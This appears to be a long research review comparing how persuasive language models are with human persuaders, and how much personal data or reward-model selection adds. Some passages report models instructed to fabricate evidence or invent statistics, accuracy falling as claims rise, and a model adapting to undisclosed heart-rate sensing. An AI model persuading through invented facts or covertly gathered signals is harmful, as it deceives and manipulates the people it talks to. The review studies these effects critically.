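The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. In tailored conversations, the reward model also received the participant's personal information, so it could select the reply predicted to persuade that person most.

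### What tailoring added

Tailored conversations moved opinion by 0.43 percentage points more than generic ones (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), averaged over all methods and experiments. Generic conversations moved it by 8.5 points, so tailoring made conversations about 5% more effective. Because the interval excludes zero, this is the best evidence that tailoring helps in conversation. The gain is far too small for most other experiments to detect, so it doesn't conflict with the null result for static messages.

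Hackenburg and colleagues write that the gain never exceeds one point with any method. That is true of their 11 estimates, which range from −0.20 to +0.94, but the estimates are imprecise, and the widest interval reaches +2.17. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere. Weighted by precision, the four estimates that involve a reward model average 0.67 points and the other seven average 0.36. The standard error of that difference is about 0.25, so it is unclear whether the methods with a reward model used personal information better than the others.

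The experiments also measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | +0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling it to supply facts, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Adding a reward model to openly available Llama models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
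| Training a model with ten times the computing power | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025, not August 2024 | +3.50 | 8.6 to 8.9 |
| Having a conversation, not sending one message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 | 6.1 |
| Having a conversation, not sending one message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 | 6.9 |

Tailoring produced the smallest gain in the table, although the reward model's gain for commercial models (95% CI 0.21 to 1.05) is not clearly larger. The researchers predicted the figure for computing power from a line fitted through models of different sizes, using outside estimates of the commercial models' sizes. Among commercial models alone, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, by 10.5.

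A short instruction to supply facts added about five times as much persuasion as tailoring did, and it requires no personal data. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the comparison could differ for current models.

### Facts, claim density and accuracy

The researchers assigned eight persuasion strategies at random, one of which was the instruction to supply facts. Models with this instruction were told to lead with evidence, data and research findings that the person was unlikely to know. In the third experiment, they made an average of 22 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 4 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

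Strategies with more claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change (95% CI 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claim density and persuasiveness was 0.77, but the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions.

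These results don't show that a model can persuade people simply by making more claims. The researchers randomized the strategies, not the number of claims, and the instruction to supply facts also told models to cite experts and correct misconceptions. At 0.30 points per claim, the roughly 17 extra claims in the third experiment should have added about 5 points, but the strategy added 2.8. In the same experiment, a strategy that emphasized how many other people agreed raised the number of claims from 4 to 12 but was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. The content of the claims must matter too, and later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

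Models that made more claims tended to make less accurate ones. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other strategies and 62% when the researchers told it to supply facts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 82% to 72% in the third experiment. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was much less persuasive.

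The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth, and its persuasiveness did not increase (−0.73 points, P = 0.16). This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. More convincingly, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

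The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy, training and tailoring. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### A conversation already adapts to the other person

The generic models in these experiments also learned about the people they were talking to during the conversation. Someone who opposes net zero because of their heating bill is likely to mention it in their first reply, and a generic model can respond to that just as a tailored one would. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added benefit of having personal information in advance, not the full benefit of adapting an argument to a person.

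The length of the conversations fits this explanation. In the first experiment, participants sent fewer messages on average in tailored conversations than in generic ones, under all eight strategies and in both rounds. The difference was about 0.3 messages out of nearly 7. A model that already has someone's reasons may need fewer turns to address them, although participants could also have lost interest sooner.

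These experiments don't isolate how much adapting to people's replies adds to a model's persuasiveness. Conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than single messages, and adaptation may account for part of that. But participants in conversations also spent longer on the subject and probably encountered more arguments. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a model deliver a generic case one part per turn, without seeing the replies. If that persuaded people as much as a real conversation, adaptation would add little.

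Two of the eight strategies depended especially heavily on learning about the person, and both did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing, in which the model explores someone's values and then presents the issue in terms of them, was 0.78 points less persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the person's views and listens before it argues, was 1.53 points less persuasive. In the third experiment, models using these strategies made only about two factual claims per conversation, so the loss of evidence may have outweighed any gain from adapting. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the same strategies might work better for human persuaders, for example if people see an AI as less empathic.

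The 0.43-point figure is the relevant one for a campaign that already has a chatbot and is deciding whether to buy voter data, because voters will tell the chatbot about themselves anyway. It probably underestimates how much better arguments work when they suit the person. Personal information could also be more useful in debates like those Salvi and colleagues ran, where participants defended assigned sides and so revealed less of what they believed in what they wrote.

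### Information the models did not have

The tailored models received participants' own written reasons for their views, which partly supplied the "rich psychological characteristics" that Teeny and Matz had found missing from the earlier experiment on written messages. A campaign would usually have to guess a voter's reasons for opposing a policy.

The models had no personality scores, purchase records, browsing history or social media posts. They also had no memory of earlier conversations with the same person, which a chatbot someone uses every day could build up over months. Any of these might help more than the information the researchers provided.

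Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain as support for theories in which different people respond to a message in much the same way. If those theories are right, better data about people would not make tailoring much more persuasive either. The experiments are good evidence for this with political attributes and stated reasons, but weaker evidence about differences that those data would not reveal.

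### Customized conversations about immigration and schools

The two 2024 experiments by Argyle and colleagues included conversations as well as single messages, but they cannot isolate the effect of tailoring in conversation. GPT-4 received the participant's background in both persuasive conversation groups, so there was no generic conversation for comparison. Each group had a little over 300 people, and every conversation lasted six turns.

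In one group, GPT-4 argued directly for a position. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that relies on questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Argyle and colleagues predicted that motivational interviewing would persuade people most and a single generic message least. Instead, direct conversations worked about as well as single messages. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Giving GPT-4 both a profile and six turns to use it therefore produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

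This result may be compatible with the finding that conversations beat single messages by about 3 points, although the two seem to conflict. In the larger study, conversation increased the effect of a message by roughly half. A similar increase on the 2.5 to 4 points that Argyle and colleagues' messages achieved would be 1.25 to 2 points, close to the smallest difference they could reliably detect. The weak result for motivational interviewing also fits the finding about facts, since Argyle and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in those conversations.

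### Tailored debates with invented statistics

Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Timm and colleagues (2025), who instructed models to invent plausible statistics and use them in debates tailored to the participant. The models were significantly better than standard human arguments at changing people's positions.

That comparison changes who makes the argument, whether it is tailored, and whether the evidence is real, so any of the three could explain the advantage. Researchers could measure the effect of tailoring by running a generic debate with the same invented statistics, and the effect of fabrication by running a tailored debate with real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate evidence and it became no more persuasive, which is a weak reason to doubt that fabrication explains the advantage.

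### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* tested tailoring based on information that people do not knowingly provide. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the four, the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the participant's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. They told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

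Before this disclosure, participants rated the conversations with sensing an average of 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for those without. Afterward, the difference shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the change.

People's opinions also shifted further toward the chatbot's position when sensing was on, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale across the whole session (95% CI 0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

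A shift of 0.57 points would be nearly 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times the gain from tailoring in the large experiments. The estimate is probably too high by chance, since there were only 24 participants, and its interval includes gains as small as 1 percentage point.

It is also unclear whether the signals were responsible, because GPT-4 Turbo received them together with the instruction to adapt. When sensing was on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it was off, and conversations were about 0.8 turns shorter. It may have become more persuasive by asking fewer questions and asserting more, since the strategies that relied on drawing people out did worst in the large experiments. The researchers could test this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same instruction with another person's heart rate and pupil measurements. If it persuaded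 people just as well, the signals would not be the reason.

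## Stronger human opponents: paid persuaders, debaters and canvassers

The crowdworkers who debated GPT-4 had a few minutes, no training and no bonus for winning, so GPT-4 may have beaten people who weren't trying very hard. Studies of written messages have a similar weakness. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that when earlier models were as persuasive as people on political issues, the human texts came from non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms and could be of poor quality. To give models harder opponents, one team has since paid crowdworkers extra for winning, and another has recruited debaters and professional canvassers.

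### Paying people to persuade

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in a quiz. On a single day in February 2025, 1,242 Americans on Prolific took part as quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about every question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

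For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" had no written language. A third set required forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Both human and AI persuaders received the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend.

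The most accurate quiz takers won bonuses, so accepting a bad argument could cost them money, which is rarely true of people rating a policy. Human persuaders could also win a bonus, but it gave them only a small incentive. The 50 most persuasive each won £10 on top of the £5 that everyone received for about half an hour's work. About one in seven of the roughly 350 persuaders won, so the bonus was worth about £1.40 to the average persuader. Schoenegger and colleagues criticize earlier studies for paying as little as $0.50 per success, but at that rate a typical persuader here, who succeeded on six questions out of ten, would have earned $3.

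Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader wanted on 67.5% of questions with Claude and 59.9% with a human. They would have chosen that answer about half the time even if they had ignored the persuader, so these figures understate Claude's relative advantage. Each persuader's effect is clearer when quiz takers' accuracy is compared with the 70.2% scored by people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
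|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |

Across arguments for right and wrong answers, Claude changed quiz takers' accuracy by an average of 13.7 points, about 1.75 times as much as people did. Its lead was larger when arguing for wrong answers. Accuracy had less room to improve when the arguments were for right answers, and after the researchers excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, quiz takers no longer followed Claude to right answers significantly more often than they followed people (P = 0.113). Claude's lead on wrong answers remained significant without those questions.

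A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a weaker result. Quiz takers followed the model 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same kinds of question (P = 0.073). The model was significantly more persuasive than humans only when steering quiz takers toward wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the comparison uses those from the first experiment and lacks random assignment. Schoenegger and colleagues have since retitled the paper *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which fits the two results better than the original title.

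### Confidence or sheer volume

The chats differed most obviously in length, with Claude writing about 70 words per question and people writing 14. One human persuader, arguing correctly that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia, wrote only that it "sounds better". On the same question, Claude said that New Zealand is across the Tasman Sea from Australia and that the other option, "New Tasmania", does not exist. People could also lie inventively. One told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier and that the ship was named after its builder's favorite breed of dog.

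Schoenegger and colleagues looked for the cause of Claude's lead with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured feature of the text. They single out "maximizers", words of total certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used about 0.15 more of them per 100 words than people did, and each extra one per 100 words was associated with about 10 points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 points (95% CI 0.8 to 2.8), or a fifth of Claude's lead.

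When the researchers put five features into one model, maximizers still had a significant effect, of 1.4 points, but total word count did not. They infer that length alone is not enough. But the estimate for word count was 4.8 points, more than three times as large, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. These estimates don't show that maximizers matter more than length, for the reason Gelman gives about comparing P values. DeepSeek also used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Nobody randomized either feature, so confidence, length or something that goes with them, such as the number of facts, could explain the quiz results.

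Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, leaving roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders' success rate stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer against Claude's advice, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. After the same experience with a human persuader, it hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%). It seems more likely that people who caught Claude in a confident falsehood trusted it less afterward than that the drop only reflected well-informed quiz takers, who would resist more often and also comply less later. That should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too.

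### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited human persuaders with much stronger credentials than crowdworkers offered a £10 prize. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports their four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 persuadees from Prolific and 295 human persuaders.

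The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. As in the large 2025 experiments on British political issues, persuadees rated the position before and after a text conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them all to supply facts, the instruction Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in 2025. They did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human.

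| Persuader | Background and preparation | Effect against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who came through four rounds of online persuasion | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | World championship competitors with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
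| AI | Instruction to supply facts | about 13.9 |

The AI's lead was about 9 points over random laypeople and about 4 over coached debaters, the best-prepared people on the ladder. Experiments with crowdworkers therefore exaggerate how far models are ahead of skilled humans. But even this smaller lead is nearly half as large as the coached debaters' own persuasive effect.

These persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and received the issues a week ahead. They earned £140 an hour, more than ten times the rate in the GPT-4 debates. The debaters each spent about an hour and a half on about five practice conversations with real persuadees. They learned how the chat worked, but not whether they had changed anybody's mind. The tournament winners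 had learned only whether they had reached the next round.

The coaching tool let debaters look back at their own results, practice against the AI that had beaten them, and see what it would have written at important moments in their conversations. After coaching, their effect rose from 8.3 to 9.7 points, which closed only about a quarter of their gap with the AI. Some of that gain may have come from ordinary practice rather than the tool, because the uncoached and coached conversations come from successive experiments.

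The canvassers' result is the most surprising, since they did slightly worse than gifted amateurs. However, their experience is in approaching people and asking for donations, which differs from typing arguments about the state pension age. In the experiment where they competed directly with models, the models led by 5.9 points (95% CI 4.3 to 7.5), a little less than the 7 points implied by the pooled table.

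World-class debaters normally try to impress trained judges, which is a slightly different skill from changing the mind of a stranger who can leave at any time. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes typical professionals from the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The experiments provide much stronger evidence about how AIs compare with professionals in typed conversation than about how they compare with someone like Clinton.

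In the first two experiments, persuadees who talked to people were more likely to leave before giving a final rating than those who talked to the AI. This could have distorted the comparison if the least persuaded had left one group but stayed in the other. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds by trimming the group with fewer dropouts as if the extra people who stayed had been the most or the least persuaded. The AI's lead stayed above zero even at the lower bound. They also found no sign that human persuaders tired over a run of conversations.

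### Slowing the AI to human speed

The researchers suspected that the AI won by saying more. To test this, they had models match the length and speed of the elite debaters' messages in the first experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but models don't follow length instructions exactly. Some ran over the target and others fell short. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

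new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the remaining 60% would bring its overall average to 51.

With these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The interval excludes anything close to the 4-point lead that the unconstrained AI had. Any other advantages the models had over the debaters, such as wider knowledge or more patience, did not make them detectably more persuasive without the extra speed and length.

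The result explains the AI's advantage, but the advantage is still real for anyone who wants to persuade people by text, since a campaign has no reason to make its chatbot type slowly. However, the human speed depended partly on the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. A canvasser with good prepared answers might close some of the gap.

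### Are the facts what persuades?

Writing faster and at greater length lets a persuader include more information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and limiting its speed and length cut that to about 12. Groups with a higher average claim density were more persuasive. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups, and about as much among the human groups alone.

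Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether being an AI made a persuader more persuasive after accounting for the number of claims. In one analysis, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.9 points. When they included the slowed AI, the difference was 1.4 points in the opposite direction. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Persuadees' ratings of their partner support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more humanlike. If warmth had been the AI's main advantage, one would expect the opposite pattern.

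This evidence makes the amount of information the leading explanation but does not prove it. The experiment changed message length and waiting time together, which reduced the number of claims. A persuadee who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, and a shorter message leaves less room to explain why a fact matters. Either could reduce persuasion even if the number of claims had no effect.

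The correlations could also have other explanations. A persuadee who is already coming to agree may keep the conversation going, which gives the persuader time to make more claims. Persuaders who know many facts may also choose better ones, so part of the apparent effect of quantity could be due to quality.

The number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. Persuadees in a live chat can rarely check a statistic, so a false one may work as well as a true one. The number of claims may also be partly a proxy for something else, such as effort or apparent expertise, in which case their accuracy would matter little. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the AI's advantage didn't depend on dishonesty, but a persuasive model could still be dishonest.

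The size of the effect fits the idea that later claims add less. If slowing the AI lowered its persuasive effect by about 4.2 points while its claims fell from 37 to 12, each doubling of claims added roughly 2.6 points. At the flat rate of 0.30 points per claim from the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims should have lowered the effect by 7.5 points. This rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that a debater who goes from 10 claims to 20 gains as much as a model that goes from 20 to 40.

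A more decisive test would fix the length and speed of the messages and vary only the number of claims, filling the remaining space with explanation or repetition. Outsiders can't easily search the conversations for other explanations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow researchers to share such transcripts. One reason is that others could use them to train persuasive models. The team has published 24 examples and the measures it calculated from the rest.

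### An advantage without a profile

Neither team seems to have given its models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade. The instructions to Claude, which Schoenegger and colleagues print in full, contain the question, the right answer or trend, the side to argue and who writes first, but nothing about the quiz taker. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a prompt about supplying facts and mention no personal attributes among the information the models received.

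If that description is complete, the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers did not come from supplied personal data. Even against coached debaters, the lead is about ten times the 0.43 points that a profile added in the 2025 experiments. The models, like the human persuaders, could respond to whatever persuadees revealed in conversation. But they are unlikely to be much better at this than good debaters, because the two tied under human limits, and a better sense of what suits a particular person should have helped with short messages too.

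### Asking for money

People can change their rating on an opinion scale without giving anything up, and what makes them agree with a cause may not make them act on it. In the fourth experiment, persuadees could therefore donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. A control group had the same choice after a conversation about something unrelated.

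The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the human canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers took part. The researchers instructed Claude to concentrate on giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, because this approach had worked in an earlier study of political action.

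Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers raised it by 6.6, or about 21 pence and 7 pence per person. The June version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points, and the interval around the canvassers' effect extended down to zero. That version also found that Claude persuaded more people to give something and that its donors gave more on average.

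Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including six that Claude's instructions did not mention. The gap was widest for helping people make a concrete plan to give. These ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked, because someone who has just enjoyed a conversation and given money may rate everything about it more highly.

The donation result makes it harder to dismiss the AI's advantage as a matter of how people fill in opinion scales, but it is weaker evidence about fundraising. The AppcoUK donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money. Canvassers are probably selected and trained to persuade strangers to give that much, and getting someone to donate a spare pound at the end of an online chat may require little of that skill.

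### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees back, and added the results to the paper in November. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. People who had taken part in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

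About 85% of the AI's effect and nearly all of the human effect had disappeared by the follow-up. The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't, but such differences are unlikely to explain most of so steep a decline. For a campaign that reaches people in the week before an election, the immediate effects matter more than the lasting ones. Anyone hoping to change people's views permanently would have to repeat the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether repetition would sustain the effect or add to it. In the quiz, Claude became less persuasive with repetition, though mainly when it was arguing for falsehoods.

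### Typing to strangers

Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to text, and the results from the slowed AI make that limit more important than usual. People speak much faster than they type, so a canvasser on a doorstep or a debater on the phone might deliver far more information in 14 minutes than the same person at a keyboard. A voice also conveys hesitation, warmth and status. The researchers cite two studies that suggest these cues may have only modest effects. In one, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. In the other, high-quality nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared people with a model, so we still don't know whether people who could speak would be as persuasive as the AI.

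The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to convince. A friend, a doctor or a local union representative may persuade with far fewer than 37 claims, because the listener already trusts them. The persuadees had volunteered for the conversation, were paid about £12 an hour, and gave the AI time to present its facts. That favors the AI, because its strength seems to be the number of facts it can present.

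## What the experiments share and where they differ

Eight experiments, or groups of experiments, supply most of the evidence on whether models out-persuade people and whether personal information helps. Only the GPT-4 debates and the charity appeals tested both. (In the table, "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

| Experiment | Human persuaders | Known about the persuadee | Format and length | Comparison and outcome | AI over humans | Tailored over generic |
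|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates (2025) | Crowdworkers | Six survey answers | Live; GPT-4 limited to one or two sentences per stage | Debates between people; agreement, 1 to 5 | +81.2% odds with a profile, +21.9% without (n.s.) | +48.7% odds (n.s., as corrected in September 2026) |
| Political messages (2024) | None | One to nine attributes | Static; about 200 words | No message; policy support, 0 to 100 | Not tested | −1.4 pp (n.s.) |
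| Rome and sneaker advertisements (2024) | None | One personality trait | Static; a short advertisement | Generic advertisement; rating, 1 to 7 | Not tested | +0.43 points for Rome, n.s. for sneakers |
| Immigration and schools (2025) | None | Demographics, party, ideology | Static, or live for six turns | Control groups; policy views | Not tested | No detectable difference (static only) |
| Charity appeals (2026) | Behavioral scientists, then crowdworkers | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Static; 30 to 39 words on average | Human appeals; share of a 10-cent bonus | +1.5 and +2.8 pp | +0.02 SD (n.s.) and +0.12 SD |
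| British political chats (2025) | None | Own rating and reasons, later also nine attributes | Live; two to ten turns | Neutral chat; agreement, 0 to 100 | Not tested | +0.43 pp |
| Quiz (2025) | Crowdworkers competing for a bonus | Nothing supplied | Live; Claude about 70 words per question, people 14 | Human persuaders; answer chosen | +7.6 pp | Not tested |
| Expert contests (2026) | Laypeople, canvassers, elite debaters | Apparently nothing supplied | Live; AI 294 words per message, elite debaters 54 | Neutral chat; agreement, 0 to 100 | +4.1 to +8.2 pp | Not tested |

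The canvassers and champion debaters faced models that had no profile, while the largest test of tailoring had no human persuaders. So none of these experiments shows how much a profile would increase a model's lead over a skilled person.

### An average of seven studies

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined studies that directly compared models with people. They searched five databases for English-language papers on AI with a word such as "persuasion" in the title, published between December 2022 and May 22, 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 112 papers and read 49 in full. They rejected 38 because of the study design and four because the statistics they needed were missing, which left seven studies with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants.

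The studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues divided each difference between models and people by the standard deviation of the outcome. With a small correction for sample size, this gives a measure called Hedges' g. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 (95% CI −0.05 to 0.09, P = 0.53). If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that difference would be 0.6 points, and the top of the interval would be 2.7 points.

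The individual results varied a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Neither the model, the format (single message or conversation) nor the topic explained the variation on its own, but together they seemed to explain 82% of the differences between studies.

That 82% is not worth much. The analysis fits six coefficients to 12 comparisons, and Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that it may be fitting noise. One coefficient makes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal. The formula also fails on the quiz, which is one of the seven studies it was fitted to:

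0.442 (baseline) − 0.271 (topic) − 0.236 (Claude 3) = −0.065

A negative value means that people were more persuasive than the model, but in the quiz Claude clearly beat people.

The analysis also doesn't account for who the human persuaders were. Nearly half of the participants come from one study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, according to Noels and colleagues, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign video advertisements. In conversation, GPT-4 was compared with crowdworkers. Claude may look weaker than GPT-4 in this analysis because it was compared with stronger human persuasion.

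Current models are probably much more persuasive than this average suggests. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, seven used single messages, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) have since tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people, and the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models did best and Grok did worst. Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in their average one at a time by date and found that it rose from a slight human advantage to about zero, though the later studies also used conversations more often.

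The average can't show whether tailoring helps either, because only the GPT-4 debates included tailoring. Noels and colleagues cover many more studies, up to October 2025, but they classify the results as superhuman, on par or inferior without pooling them.

### Putting the effects on one scale

A cruder way to compare the experiments is to express each effect as a share of the full scale. A scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points long, so tailored GPT-4's lead of 0.36 points over human debaters is 9% of the scale (0.36 / 4). In the 2026 contests, AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, or 8.2%.

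Salvi and colleagues report the other comparisons in their debates as odds. Assuming that points rise in proportion to the logarithm of the odds, generic GPT-4's lead over people was roughly:

0.36 × log 1.219 / log 1.812 = 0.12 points, or 3% of the scale

| Comparison | Share of the scale | Approximate 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored GPT-4 against human debaters | 9% | 3% to 15% |
| Generic GPT-4 against human debaters | 3% | −3% to 9% |
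| AI without a profile against random laypeople, 2026 | 8.2% | 6.7% to 9.7% |
| Tailored against generic GPT-4, debates (as corrected in September 2026) | 6% | −0.4% to 12% |
| Tailored against generic conversations, British politics | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Tailored against generic messages, American politics | −1.4% | −3.6% to 0.8% |

The 9% and 8.2% figures are close partly by coincidence. The 2026 models apparently had no profile of the people they were trying to persuade, so the comparable result from the debates is the lead of about 3% for GPT-4 without a profile. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lead as large as the one in 2026.

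The human persuaders also had quite different effects on their audiences. In the GPT-4 debates, people who faced another person moved away from their opponent's position on average, whereas the random laypeople in the 2026 study moved persuadees 4.7 points toward the persuader's position. Dividing by the length of the scale also treats one step on the five-point scale as 25 points out of 100, and respondents may not use it that way.

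This scale measures how strongly people agreed with something, so the quiz and the advertisements don't fit on it. The quiz's 7.6 points are a difference in how often people chose an answer. A gain of 0.43 on a seven-point rating of an advertisement would be 7% of the rating scale, but it is a change in what people thought of the advertisement.

### What researchers mean by "personalized"

In the GPT-4 debates, "personalized" meant that GPT-4 had a demographic profile of its opponent. In the advertisements for Rome, it meant that ChatGPT tailored the text to a personality trait. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), it meant that GPT-4 Turbo responded to each participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 20% among the 2,190 participants, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory. That figure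 measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the evidence in it, rather than the effect of personalization alone.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, let some participants choose the topic. These participants described a real decision they faced, and a model turned it into a proposition such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." GPT-5 then argued against the side the participant leaned toward. Other participants discussed propositions taken from the GPT-4 debates.

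GPT-5 changed opinions more in both the personalized and standard groups than in control conversations about something else. The personalized group had 106 people and conversations of 2 to 10 turns, while the standard group had 32 people and four-turn conversations. The reported totals leave only nine people for the control group. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can influence people on decisions they care about, but not that adapting an argument to the person makes it more persuasive, because the two groups also differed in topic and conversation length.

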